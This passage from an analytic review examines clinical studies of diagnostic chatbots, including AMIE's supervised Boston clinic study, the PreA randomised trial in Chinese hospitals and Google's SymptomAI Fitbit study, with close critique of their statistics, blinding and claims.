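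Of the 140 patients who agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a chat and 100 finished it. Technical problems on the patient's side or departures from the protocol ended seven chats, and system failures ended five. The other two patients turned out to have a concern that the study excluded. Two of the 100 then missed their appointments. One had recovered, and the other was outside Massachusetts on the day of a video visit, and state law does not allow video visits with patients who are out of state. Both saw their doctors later and had come to no harm. The analysis covers the remaining 98.

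The participants represent about 7% of the clinic's urgent care visits and were younger than its usual patients. More than half of all urgent care visits were by people over 60, whereas 51% of participants were under 50. Recruitment was slow, so the researchers raised the payment for taking part from $25 to $50. The doctors who supervised the chats said older patients often needed more time because they typed slowly or had long medication lists and complicated histories. The study therefore had relatively few of the patients who are hardest to interview by text.

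The two patients with excluded concerns are a small example of how difficult it can be to establish the chief complaint. The clinic had booked each of them for another problem, but during the chat one turned out to want to discuss something related to pregnancy and the other a mental health concern. These mismatches came to light because the topics were off limits. If a patient had booked for a cough but wanted to talk about back pain, the chat would have continued, so there were at least two mismatches. The two cases also show that a clinic cannot keep sensitive subjects away from an agent by screening the stated reason for the visit.

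### From the chat to the chart review

AMIE took each patient through five phases. It first asked for basic details and the chief complaint. It then took a history, choosing questions based on the possible diagnoses so far and the information still missing. In the third phase it tested those diagnoses with further questions and summarised the case for the patient to correct. It then presented possible diagnoses and, if the patient asked, next steps to raise with the clinician, with a warning that these were only possibilities. Finally, it answered questions until the patient chose to stop, and sometimes revised its assessment as it did so. Naming possible diagnoses to patients carried a risk, which g-AMIE's design avoids.

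A doctor watched every chat live through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. Seven internal medicine specialists took turns supervising, with their cameras and microphones off. After each chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient, answered any concerns and corrected any errors. After a pilot with the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment to check that the supervision was working, and made no changes.

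The patient's clinician, who was never the supervisor, received the transcript and a summary before the visit. These included AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a management plan covering tests, treatment and follow-up, but the researchers withheld it from the patient and clinician so that it could be compared with the clinician's own plan. The researchers call all of these clinicians primary care providers (PCPs), a group that included nurse practitioners, doctors in training and fully qualified doctors.

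Eight weeks after the visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's chart, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on the most reasonable final diagnosis. Two of the three then judged how well AMIE's list matched it.

### What zero safety stops can prove

Supervisors had instructions to stop a chat if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, if the chat caused significant distress, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. They did not stop any of the 100 chats.

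The preprint describes three cases in which supervisors had to add or correct something. One supervisor asked about further symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the *Lancet* version, supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. The *Lancet* count is probably broader, and "as many as" suggests that some chats may be counted twice. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, calls the additions frequent, which seems too strong for six chats in 100. It is safest to say that supervisors had something to correct or add in three to six chats.

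Two of the three cases in the preprint concerned emergencies, where an omission can do the most harm. Without a supervisor, the omission might have gone unnoticed until the appointment, up to five days later.

It is tempting to read zero stops in 100 chats as a risk of zero, but a system that rarely causes trouble will often get through 100 chats without any. Suppose that each chat has the same probability p of needing a stop, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats is then (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. If p is 1%, this chance is 37%, so a system that needed stopping once in every 100 chats would pass the test more than a third of the time. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

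(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

Statisticians shorten this to the "rule of three": after n trials with no events, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. For the Boston study, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, doctors would have needed to stop a chat in about 43 of the clinic's 1,452 urgent care visits. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 chats without a stop.

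Even the 3% limit is somewhat too favorable to AMIE, because it pools results from two models. After 50 encounters, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected only a minimal loss in performance, but the study was not designed to test this. With roughly 50 chats on each model, the upper limit for either one alone is about 6%.

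The limit also applies only to similar patients under similar conditions. Triage staff had already removed the emergencies, and AMIE did not send any participant to emergency care, so Brodeur and colleagues say its ability to handle emergencies in practice remains unstudied. The patients knew a doctor was watching, which may have made them less likely to argue with AMIE or confront it with claims they had found online. A stop also depended on the supervisor spotting a danger from the conversation alone. Under these conditions, the result is good evidence that AMIE does not often alarm an attentive doctor, but it provides little evidence about rare, serious failures, which matter most once thousands of patients use a system without live supervision.

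### How often AMIE named the final diagnosis

AMIE ranked the final diagnosis first in 55 of the 98 cases (56%), in the top three in 73 (75%) and in the top seven in 88 (90%). No further matches appeared below seventh place. Press accounts of the *Lancet* version are consistent with these figures. Yesil also gives 90%, and Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports a match in more than half of cases. With only 98 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the 56% is about 46% to 66%.

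The reviewers counted a diagnosis as correct even if it was "very close, but not exact", as eight of the 88 matches were. If only exact matches are counted, AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis in 82% of cases.

The researchers did not calculate the same figures for the clinicians, so the 56% cannot be compared with a human score. AMIE's higher scores with actors are also a poor comparison, because a written scenario has a definite answer, while many urgent care problems clear up before anyone finds the cause.

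A diagnostic test, such as a scan or a blood test, confirmed the final diagnosis in only 46 of the 98 cases. In the other 52 it rested on a clinician's judgement, and in 35 of these no specialist was involved either. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher when there was no test, although the difference was not significant. One likely reason is that minor, familiar illnesses need no test and are easier to recognise. Another is that a clinician who had read AMIE's list of possible diagnoses might have recorded one of them. The reviewers, who could not see AMIE's output, would then have found that diagnosis in the chart and scored AMIE as correct. The 46 confirmed cases are therefore a better measure of AMIE's accuracy. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reports that accuracy remained high in this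 group, though 46 patients are too few for a precise estimate.

AMIE recorded its list of diagnoses and its confidence after every turn. The researchers compared the 55 chats in which its final top diagnosis was correct with the 43 in which it was not, using an automated grader to score the lists throughout. In the successful chats, the list was already much more accurate after the first exchange, and further questions improved it. In the unsuccessful ones, the list was about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. This fits the older finding that physicians often form the right hypothesis from the chief complaint alone. It also suggests that more questions do not usually correct a poor initial list.

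AMIE's confidence rose during both kinds of chat, and its uncertainty did not differ significantly between them. A clinician therefore could not use AMIE's stated confidence to decide which of its diagnoses to doubt. Brodeur and colleagues point out that doctors' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy.

### The comparison with the clinicians

Eight internal medicine specialists compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those in the clinicians' notes, without being told which were which. Three of them rated each case, and the researchers used the median rating. The specialists judged the two lists of diagnoses equally good in 67 cases, and preferred the clinician's in 18 and AMIE's in 13. They judged the management plans equally good in 47 cases, and preferred the clinician's in 26 and AMIE's in 25. They also scored each list and plan separately on a five-point scale.

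| Number of the 98 cases with the top score | AMIE | PCPs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the differential diagnosis | 59 | 66 | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 64 | 74 | 0.1 |
| Safety of the plan | 86 | 87 | 1.0 |
| Practicality of the plan | 73 | 91 | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | 66 | 86 | 0.004 |

The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. The other differences were not significant, though a study of 98 patients can miss a moderate one. The specialists scored AMIE's plans unfavourably for appropriateness in four cases and for safety in two, but scored none of the clinicians' plans unfavourably on either.

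Brodeur and colleagues wanted a fairer comparison than the earlier text-chat studies, so the Boston clinicians worked as they normally do, in person or by video. But this let them examine patients, hear their voices and read their medical records, none of which AMIE could do. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam say this explains the gap in practicality and cost, because someone who knows less has to consider more diagnoses and order more tests. That is plausible, but AMIE may also simply order too much, as the chatbots tested by Si and colleagues did. The Boston study cannot separate the two explanations, because only AMIE wrote plans from the transcript alone.

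The clinicians could also use AMIE's work. In at least 44 of the 98 cases, they had looked at its transcript or summary before the visit, and in 25 of these they thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. If a clinician adopted AMIE's best idea, the specialists would have seen two similar lists and rated them equal. The 67 ties are therefore weak evidence that AMIE and the clinicians reason equally well. In a cleaner test, the clinicians would have written down their diagnoses before opening AMIE's summary, or a random half of them would not have been shown it.

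The researchers' steps to hide who had written what created further problems. AMIE usually listed more diagnoses, so they cut both lists to the length of the shorter one. This removed any correct diagnosis that AMIE had placed lower down, but it also hid how unfocused its full list may have been. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite every plan in the same format, with exactly two steps each for tests, treatment and follow-up. A check of 30 rewritten AMIE outputs found one addition and two changes that were clinically significant. The specialists could often tell the source, though not reliably. They guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct.

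The study did not address whether AMIE interviews patients better than a clinician does. The specialists did not rate any clinician's interview, and the questions on their form referred to "the AI". They gave AMIE the top score for establishing the presenting complaint in 97 of 98 chats. It received unfavourable scores most often for the family history, in four chats. On the four items that both groups scored, including empathy and understanding the patient's concerns, patients gave lower ratings than the specialists. The patients' ratings also tended to be lower than those from actors in earlier AMIE studies. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this difference may reflect a basic limitation of testing with actors.

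### Fitting AMIE into the clinic's work

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of these (27%) they said they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. Nobody knows whether clinicians read the transcript before the other 38 visits, and they may have been less likely to. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's electronic records, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it to the clinician. Some clinicians also disliked getting the transcript outside their preparation time, because they then had to review the same patient more than once. Better software could probably solve both problems.

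Clinicians who had looked at the material rated it helpful in 33 of 44 visits and somewhat unhelpful in four. They rated it somewhat harmful in one visit. In interviews, the ten clinicians who had seen the most participants compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student and said that they could spend the visit checking information instead of collecting it. Patients also arrived with a clearer account of their problem. The supervisors were positive too, but they worried that a clinician might fix on AMIE's suggestions too early and that a long conversation about possible diseases could feed health anxiety.

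Google announced the *Lancet* publication under a more ambitious title, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The evidence for this benefit is mainly what clinicians and patients said in surveys and interviews. Some clinicians reported building rapport more quickly, but without a comparison group, the study cannot show that their relationships with patients were better than they would have been otherwise. Google researchers Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam themselves write that the study does not support quantitative claims about AMIE's benefit over the clinic's usual way of working.

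The study also does not show that AMIE saves doctors' time. A doctor watched every chat in full and talked to the patient afterwards, so the arrangement almost certainly used more medical time than it saved. Live supervision also caused many of the technical difficulties. Patients had to log in with special passwords, share their screens and set up a microphone, often with the supervisor's help. Phones were banned for the same reason. Without live supervision, AMIE would be easier to use and would reach more people, but nobody would be there to catch omissions and errors like those the Boston supervisors dealt with.

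### The randomised study with Included Health

Google announced the larger study with Included Health in February 2026. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) describes plans to recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare Google's AI with standard clinical practice. The study still needed ethics board approval at the time, but Palepu and Schaekermann have since reported that it is under way.

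Randomisation provides the comparison that the Boston study lacked. If patients are randomly assigned to use the AI or not, the two groups should be similar at the start, so a later difference in their care is more likely to be due to the AI. Recruiting nationwide should also bring in a wider range of patients and illnesses than one Boston clinic. Because the care is virtual, the clinicians cannot physically examine patients, which removes one of their advantages over AMIE.

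The announcement leaves out details that will affect how much the study can establish, including the number of patients, the outcomes, and how closely doctors will supervise the AI. The number of patients is especially important for judging safety. If 1,000 patients use the AI and none has a serious problem, the true rate of serious problems could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, the 95% upper confidence limit given by the rule of three.

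## PreA before specialist visits at two Chinese hospitals

PreA, short for "preassessment", is a chatbot that interviewed patients at two hospitals in western China and gave the specialist a report just before the visit. Unlike the Boston clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues, the PreA trial randomly assigned patients to use the chatbot or go without it. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, report shorter consultations and higher ratings from both patients and doctors. The trial is good evidence that PreA saved doctors time, but it did not test whether more patients got the right diagnosis.

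### A substitute for the missing referral

In a system with strong primary care, a general doctor takes the first history, orders early tests and writes to the specialist. Many patients in China skip this step and go directly to a large hospital, where the specialist has a few minutes with them and no referral letter. PreA fills the general doctor's role. It runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and relies on prompts and surrounding software rather than medical fine-tuning.

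The researchers co-designed PreA with the kinds of people who would use it. In the first round, 120 patients and caregivers, 36 community health workers, 38 nurses and 15 physicians from 11 provinces tested the chatbot and helped find harmful or biased answers. In the second round, PreA interviewed simulated patients who understood medical language poorly, and a panel of four doctors and a graduate student trained in AI ethics scored the conversations.

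PreA first asks about the patient's symptoms and history, then offers one to three possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each. Its report to the specialist adds suggested tests and treatment. Patients can speak or type, and a relative can answer for them. Because people in the workshops wanted a short interview, the developers aimed for eight to ten conversational turns. This limit is tight for a patient like the man with indigestion, who had twelve relevant facts to report. PreA would have about nine turns to find out about his pain on the stairs.

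### Training on local consultations made PreA worse

Before the trial, the researchers tested whether training PreA on real local consultations would improve it. They collected recordings of 515 visits to rural clinics and urban health centres, most of them in low-income areas, and fine-tuned a copy of PreA on the transcripts. Both versions then interviewed 300 simulated patients, and experts rated the reports without knowing which version had written them.

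The tuned copy did worse than the original on every measure. Its average score for history-taking was 3.86 out of 5, compared with 4.56 for the original. It scored 2.47 against 4.67 for diagnosis and 2.21 against 4.23 for ordering tests. It failed to give a needed diagnosis for 30% of the patients and to suggest needed tests for 39%. It also skipped questions that guidelines recommend, and its tone became unfriendly. Tao and colleagues found the same shortcomings in the human consultations, so the copy had learned them from overstretched clinics.

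The researchers conclude that co-design is a better strategy than collecting local data. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because both versions were co-designed and one then had extra training that overrode its instructions. The comparison didn't include a plain GPT-4o mini, so it can't show how much co-design contributed. The original version also had an advantage, since the researchers had refined it on 300 other patients from the same simulated batch, using the same experts' scores. The result is still a useful warning about training on raw transcripts, which Tu and colleagues also found to be poor training data for AMIE.

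### The three-arm trial

Between February and April 2025, researchers approached patients in the waiting rooms of teaching hospitals in Guilin and Gansu. They randomly assigned 2,138 people to three groups. One group used PreA alone on a phone, another used it with help from a medical assistant, and the third went straight to the specialist. The analysis covers 2,069 people and 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. More than a fifth of the participants were relatives or other carers, and 37% had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan. The trial excluded people with psychological disorders.

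Consultations averaged 4.41 minutes without PreA and 3.14 minutes for patients who had used it alone, a reduction of 28.7% (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 34.8%). Specialists' average rating of how much the report helped them coordinate care rose from 1.73 to 3.69 on a five-point scale. Patients' ratings of ease of communicating with the doctor rose from 3.44 to 3.99. Patients also found the doctor more attentive, although those with high incomes and those in paediatric departments reported no significant gain.

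Help from an assistant made no detectable difference to any of these results. That is encouraging for hospitals without spare staff, but only people who could communicate by mobile phone and complete a questionnaire were eligible.

### Where the time went

The 28.7% covers only the time in the consulting room. The picture changes once the interview and the doctor's reading time are included.

| Average minutes per patient | Without PreA | With PreA alone |
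|---|---|---|
| Patient's interview with PreA | none | 3.51 |
| Doctor's reading of the report | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Consultation | 4.41 | 3.14 |
| Total for the patient | 4.41 | 6.65 |
| Total for the doctor | 4.48 | 3.39 |

The doctor saved 1.09 minutes per patient (24%), while the patient spent an extra 2.24 minutes (51%), or about two minutes for each minute the doctor saved. In a commentary on the trial, the physician Sanjay Basu describes the saving as partly a transfer of effort to patients (Basu, 2026, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*).

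The transfer probably placed little burden on these patients. Waits at the hospitals averaged more than half an hour, so the interview mostly filled time they would have spent waiting anyway. The burden would be greater for someone who had to do the interview at home or who found it difficult. Basu worries that poor patients could end up dealing mainly with software while richer ones keep their time with a doctor.

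Doctors may have used the time they saved to see more patients. Those in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside it, but this comparison was not randomised. Each specialist had about 12 patients who used PreA. If all 12 came in one shift, the specialist would save about 16 minutes, enough for about four more consultations, which is roughly the difference observed. If they were spread over several shifts, the saving per shift would be too small to explain the difference, and the participating doctors may simply have been faster.

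It is also unclear whether shorter visits are better for patients when the usual visit lasts under five minutes. Basu cites a review of 67 countries in which the average consultation length ranged from under a minute to over 22 minutes. A doctor who already knows the history could use the spare minute to examine the patient or explain the treatment, but on average the specialists ended the visit sooner.

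### Ratings from people who knew

Basu mainly objects that two of the three primary outcomes are opinions from people who knew whether the patient had used PreA. Patients may have rated the visit more highly because they had received something new and extra attention. The specialists did not know whether an assistant had helped, but they could easily recognise a PreA report because the control report contained only the patient's age and sex.

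Almost any account of the symptoms would be more useful than that. Tao and colleagues report a 113% improvement in care coordination, which Basu considers inflated. The percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the five answers had been numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same improvement would be 268%. Basu prefers to say that ratings rose by about two points for care coordination and half a point for ease of communication.

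Tao and colleagues addressed the problem of unblinded patients in their paper, published seven months before Basu's commentary. They argue that the ratings and the recorded times both favored PreA, that doctors' notes did not differ between the groups, and that control consultations were about as long as usual. The third point helps to rule out the possibility that doctors slowed down for control patients. The other two are weaker, because shorter visits and similar notes don't show that patients' higher ratings were free of bias.

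Basu considers the time saving the most robust of the three results because it comes from hospital and platform records. But it could also be biased, since the specialists knew which patients had used PreA and could influence when the visit ended. The sparse control report is easier to defend because it reflects usual care at these hospitals.

### Reports, notes and missing notes

The researchers also compared PreA's reports with the notes that specialists wrote for 576 of the patients who had used it. The two matched on the history in 65.8% of cases, on the diagnosis in 66.7% and on the tests in 70.7%. They differed in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. In the rest, about a quarter to a third, the doctor's note was missing.

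Agreement was therefore above 90% where a note existed. But PreA could list up to three diagnoses, and the researchers counted agreement if the list included an accepted alternative. The specialists had also read the report first, so their agreement was not independent.

Experts rated PreA's reports much higher than the doctors' notes, with averages of 4.73 and 2.93 for the history and 4.49 and 2.49 for the diagnosis. However, the comparison included missing notes. If 30% of the notes were blank and received the lowest score of 1, the notes that doctors actually wrote would have averaged about 3.8 for the history, much closer to PreA's score. The comparison also left out cases in which PreA and the doctor disagreed, which were the most likely to contain PreA's mistakes. Basu adds that a report written to be complete and a note written in a hurry have different purposes, and that a more complete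 document is not necessarily more correct.

Tao and colleagues treat the missing notes as both a limitation and a finding about busy hospitals. They suggest that PreA's reports could help doctors write their notes. That would probably fill many of the gaps, but it would also make it easier for doctors to copy from the reports, which the trial deliberately prevented.

### Did the doctors copy PreA?

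A doctor under time pressure may accept a chatbot's diagnosis without thinking it through, a tendency known as automation bias. To stop specialists from pasting the report into the hospital record, the researchers had them read it on the patient's phone. They then looked for signs of its influence in 576 notes from the two PreA groups and 300 from the control group.

The researchers trained a program on two-thirds of the notes to identify which patients had used PreA, and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score was 0.57. Since 66% of the notes came from the PreA groups, tossing a coin would give a precision of about 66% and a recall of 50%, for an F1 of about 0.57. The researchers also compared the groups on the history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment, and found no significant differences. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt PreA's output directly.

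The evidence is weaker than that, because a doctor can accept a diagnosis without copying its wording. If PreA suggested reflux for the man with indigestion and the specialist agreed without asking about exertion, the note would look like any other note about reflux. The program looked for a general difference between the groups, so it could not detect such a case. Missing notes also gave it less data. The doctors' feedback suggests some influence, since 63 of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

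If the null result is correct, it also counts against PreA, because it means the report did not improve diagnoses, tests or treatment, even though it did not make them worse.

Basu argues that researchers should directly measure when doctors adopt, change or reject the chatbot's suggestions. A small trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, may come closer to doing so. In about 150 visits, doctors can use, edit or discard what the AI writes, which in one version includes a complete draft of the medical record.

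### Accuracy, harm and commercial interests

The trial did not check PreA's diagnoses against a reference standard. Basu notes that the trial also did not measure repeat visits, the time to a correct diagnosis or adverse events. He wants future trials to count how often the chatbot omits an important finding, invents one or misleads the doctor. Tao and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They call for larger trials with longer follow-up, and mention lasting benefits, cost and other settings, but not harm.

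Basu also points out commercial interests. The Chinese technology company Tencent supplied computing resources and technical support through its WeChat AI group, which is among the authors' affiliations. PreA is protected intellectual property, and its developers are discussing licences and plan to have it regulated as a medical device. PreA, like AMIE, is hard for outsiders to check, though these ties do not invalidate the results. Basu also has interests in the field, as an employee and shareholder of Waymark, which provides health services to low-income Americans.

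### Earlier and parallel trials in China

A forerunner of PreA was used at the hospital reception desk. Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model*, used recordings of 35,418 cases at ten reception sites in Wuhan and Shenzhen. About 43% of the cases were administrative, such as where to find a department, and a third were about which department to visit. In a test before the randomised trial, the chatbot's answers scored higher than the nurses' for empathy (4.12 against 3.39) and about the same for safety. Yale Scientific reports that patients in the trial were more satisfied when a chatbot assisted the nurse.

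Empathy ratings of this kind call for caution because a busy nurse could lose marks for being brief, even when the patient gets the information. When a patient asked for the gastroenterology department, a nurse gave its location and scored 2 for empathy. The chatbot gave the same location, wished the patient a nice day, offered more help and scored 4.

*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the group behind PreA ran outside hospitals. It tested P&P Care, which also runs on GPT-4o mini, with 2,113 people in 11 provinces. Everyone used the chatbot, but a randomly chosen half could first watch videos of up to 30 seconds on how to talk to it. Evaluators who read the conversations scored participants' understanding of their health needs at an average of 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without, although participants' ratings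 of their own understanding hardly differed. Brief instruction may therefore improve an interview without the patient noticing.

The trial had no usual-care group, because doctors were scarce and reluctant to be recorded. Li and colleagues instead compared the chatbot with 110 recorded clinic visits and 110 telemedicine conversations, and rated its diagnoses and choice of tests higher. This comparison was not randomised. Clinicians had examined the patient in 39% of the recorded visits, and a transcript captures little of what they found. The researchers also report that none of the chatbot's answers contained invented information, which is hard to believe over more than 21,000 conversational turns and may mean that the checks were too lenient.

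The largest trial, *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests a different conclusion from PreA's. It offered a chatbot to a random half of patients who had booked with participating doctors at a hospital in Sichuan in June 2025. The chatbot helped patients prepare but sent no report to the doctor. The main analysis covers 11,666 visits, and patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which it was available.

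Merely offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a base of about 87%, and increased the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. These changes match the chatbot's advice. When it discussed tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to developers' fear of legal liability. Caution about antibiotics could also be medically justified, but six other models varied widely in how readily they recommended medicines, so design choices probably matter too. The researchers could not determine whether patients were better off.

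These results bear on whether PreA influenced doctors. If the offer affected only those who used the chatbot, testing rose by about 16 percentage points among users (2.7 divided by 0.17). With roughly 300 notes in each group, Tao and colleagues would probably have detected an effect that large, but they could easily have missed a five-point effect.

In contrast to the PreA results, patients offered the Sichuan chatbot also gave less favourable answers than the others: 83.3% were very satisfied with the visit, compared with about 86%, and 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90%. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the difference in satisfaction may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues contrast their chatbot, which informs the patient, with tools such as PreA that do part of the clinic's work. Patients may feel heard when the doctor has just read PreA's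 report, but they may be disappointed when the doctor disagrees with advice a chatbot gave them.

The Sichuan trial could also have provided a check on PreA's time saving. Its registration, Chen's *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (2025), listed visit length as a primary outcome, but the main results published in July 2026 cover prescriptions, tests, spending and return visits.

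## SymptomAI and interviews led by the agent in a consumer app

SymptomAI is a research chatbot from Google that interviewed people through the Fitbit app and gave its list of possible diagnoses directly to them rather than to a doctor. In May 2026, Breda and colleagues published results from 13,917 users randomly assigned to one of five versions of the chatbot. The study mainly tested whether the agent or the user should lead the conversation. It also compared the chatbot with clinicians, but the clinicians only read the transcripts.

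### Five versions of one agent

All five versions ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash between June 2025 and April 2026, and only their instructions differed.

- The user-led version answered as Gemini normally would, except that it had to stay on health topics.
- The fixed version worked through a standard medical history: where the symptoms were and when they began, how severe and how frequent they were, what made them better or worse, other illnesses, risk factors, and the effect on daily life.
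- The flexible version covered much the same ground in its own words and could drop questions that made no sense, such as where in the body someone felt tired.
- The fourth version chose its own questions and showed the user its five best guesses after every reply.
- The fifth version also chose its own questions but kept its diagnoses until the end.

The agent-led versions could ask at most two questions at a time and had to finish with a summary and five possible diagnoses, each with a one-sentence reason. The two versions that chose their own questions were developed from an earlier Google prototype, Wayfinding AI. Google Research's *Towards better health conversations* describes four user studies with 163 people, in which participants found that prototype more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot. That finding rests on participants' opinions, whereas SymptomAI's diagnoses could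 be checked against a doctor's.

The user-led version could also ask questions, but it did not have to get answers before suggesting causes. Breda and colleagues published two conversations that illustrate how much the exchange matters. In one that clinicians rated as poor, the participant typed only "Fatigue". The agent replied with four questions, the participant answered "Headache", and the agent asked five more. It then suggested a broad set of causes, from anaemia to poor diet, and mentioned thyroid disorders in passing. The participant's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder.

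In the conversation rated as good, the agent asked a few questions in each of four rounds and put a urinary tract infection first on its list, which matched the reported diagnosis. But the participant had started by reporting an urgent need to urinate, pain in the lower abdomen and cloudy urine, so a doctor would probably have suspected an infection before asking anything.

### How much the agent-led interview added

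Breda and colleagues measured top-5 accuracy against the diagnosis each participant reported receiving from a healthcare provider. On average, the agent-led versions were 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one, or 27.34% in another version of the paper. The researchers do not specify whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. The agent-led versions had an accuracy of about 75%, so the user-led version's accuracy was about 47% if the gain is in percentage points, or about 59% if it is relative.

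The reported difference is probably in percentage points, not a relative difference. The researchers report that every agent-led version beat the user-led one with a p-value below 0.001. If the 517 cases that clinicians reviewed were spread evenly, each version had about 100. At that size, a gap between 59% and 75% would give a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02, while a gap between 47% and 75% would easily fall below 0.001. If the difference is in percentage points, the agent-led interview found the diagnosis for about 28 more people in every 100.

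Some of that gain may have come from the format of the answer. The user-led version had no instructions to finish with a ranked list of five, so a conversation could end with general remarks that were hard to score as correct. For a later analysis with an automated grader, the researchers had Gemini write a list for any user-led conversation that lacked one. They acknowledge that this made the user-led version look better than it was, but it also isolates the effect of the questions more fairly.

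The selection of cases for the clinicians' review adds some uncertainty. The researchers favoured complete conversations that ended in a list of diagnoses, and excluded those with fewer than ten words from the user and those that Gemini classified as impossible to assess. These filters may have removed more conversations from the user-led group than from the others, so the remaining groups may not quite match the randomly assigned ones. Removing the weakest user-led conversations would make the gain look smaller than it was, so the two problems may partly offset each other.

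The direction of the result is still convincing. The gain was large, and it fits the Oxford trial of chatbots used by the public, in which people who led the conversation themselves often failed to get the right answer. Breda and colleagues write that all major consumer chatbots let the user lead at the time. A developer could change that with a page of instructions, without training a new model.

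### Standard questions or the agent's own

Top-5 accuracy was 77.51% for the two versions of the agent that followed a standard history and 72.07% for the two that chose their own questions. The other version of the paper gives 75.6% and 71.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The data are compatible with anything from a small advantage for self-chosen questions to an advantage of about ten points for the standard ones.

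The two pairs also had different instructions about diagnosis. The agents that chose their own questions were told to prefer a diagnosis that fitted the user's particular combination of symptoms, even if it was uncommon. That may help with a puzzling hospital case, but it could reduce accuracy somewhat among app users with everyday complaints, where the common explanation is usually right. An agent that chose its own questions without this instruction might have done better.

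Unlike *MedClarify*, neither agent calculated the value of each possible question, so the result has little bearing on that method. For an ordinary prompted chatbot, the study gives no reason to abandon the questions that medical students learn. A fixed list is also easier to check, because a clinic can see in advance what the agent will ask everyone.

### What an odds ratio of 2.56 means

To compare SymptomAI with clinicians, two of three family doctors read the conversation from each of the 517 cases with SymptomAI's diagnoses removed. Each listed five possible diagnoses without using a search engine or a chatbot. The third doctor then ranked their two lists and SymptomAI's without knowing who had written them. Breda and colleagues report in Google's July 2026 announcement that SymptomAI's list came first in 53.3% of cases. If the lists had been equally good, it would have come first in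 about a third.

After the ranking, the third doctor saw the participant's reported diagnosis and marked where it appeared on each list. SymptomAI's list contained it more often than the clinicians' lists did (odds ratio 2.56, or 2.47 in the other version of the paper).

This does not mean that SymptomAI was 2.56 times as accurate. SymptomAI and the clinicians assessed the same cases, so the researchers used McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results. It sets aside the cases in which both lists contained the diagnosis and the cases in which neither did. The odds ratio comes from the cases that remain:

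odds ratio = cases only SymptomAI got right / cases only the clinician got right

A ratio of 2.56 means that out of every 100 cases where either SymptomAI or the clinician was right, but not both, SymptomAI was right in about 72 and the clinician in about 28.

The odds ratio alone does not determine the difference in overall accuracy. If SymptomAI and the clinician had differed in 100 of the 517 cases, SymptomAI would have been right in 44 more cases, a lead of 8.5 percentage points. If they had differed in 200 cases, the same odds ratio would have meant a lead of 17 points. Each case had two clinicians' lists, so the researchers picked one at random for every case, repeated the whole comparison 1,000 times and reported the median.

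It is unclear how well the marking of accuracy was blinded. Breda and colleagues state that the doctors did not know who had written the lists. But they also report that SymptomAI's list was revealed after the ranking, so that the doctor could judge how complete it was, and that the doctor marked accuracy after this. A doctor who remembered the list could have recognised it, which could have influenced the decision on whether two differently worded diagnoses were clinically identical. The ranking is less open to this bias because it came before the list was revealed.

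### Clinicians who could not ask a question

The more serious limit is that the clinicians did not question the participants. The odds ratio is therefore good evidence that SymptomAI could write a better list of five diagnoses from a fixed text than these three doctors could, but it is no evidence that SymptomAI would have interviewed the participants better.

In their conclusion, Breda and colleagues go further and describe SymptomAI's "end-to-end" performance as superior to that of board-certified clinicians, although only SymptomAI led the interviews. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that clinicians might have gathered different information if they had led the interviews, but they expect the effect to be subtle. They give two reasons for this. SymptomAI also did better in the conversations that clinicians considered complete enough for a diagnosis, and Tu and colleagues found that AMIE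 gathered information about as well as doctors did.

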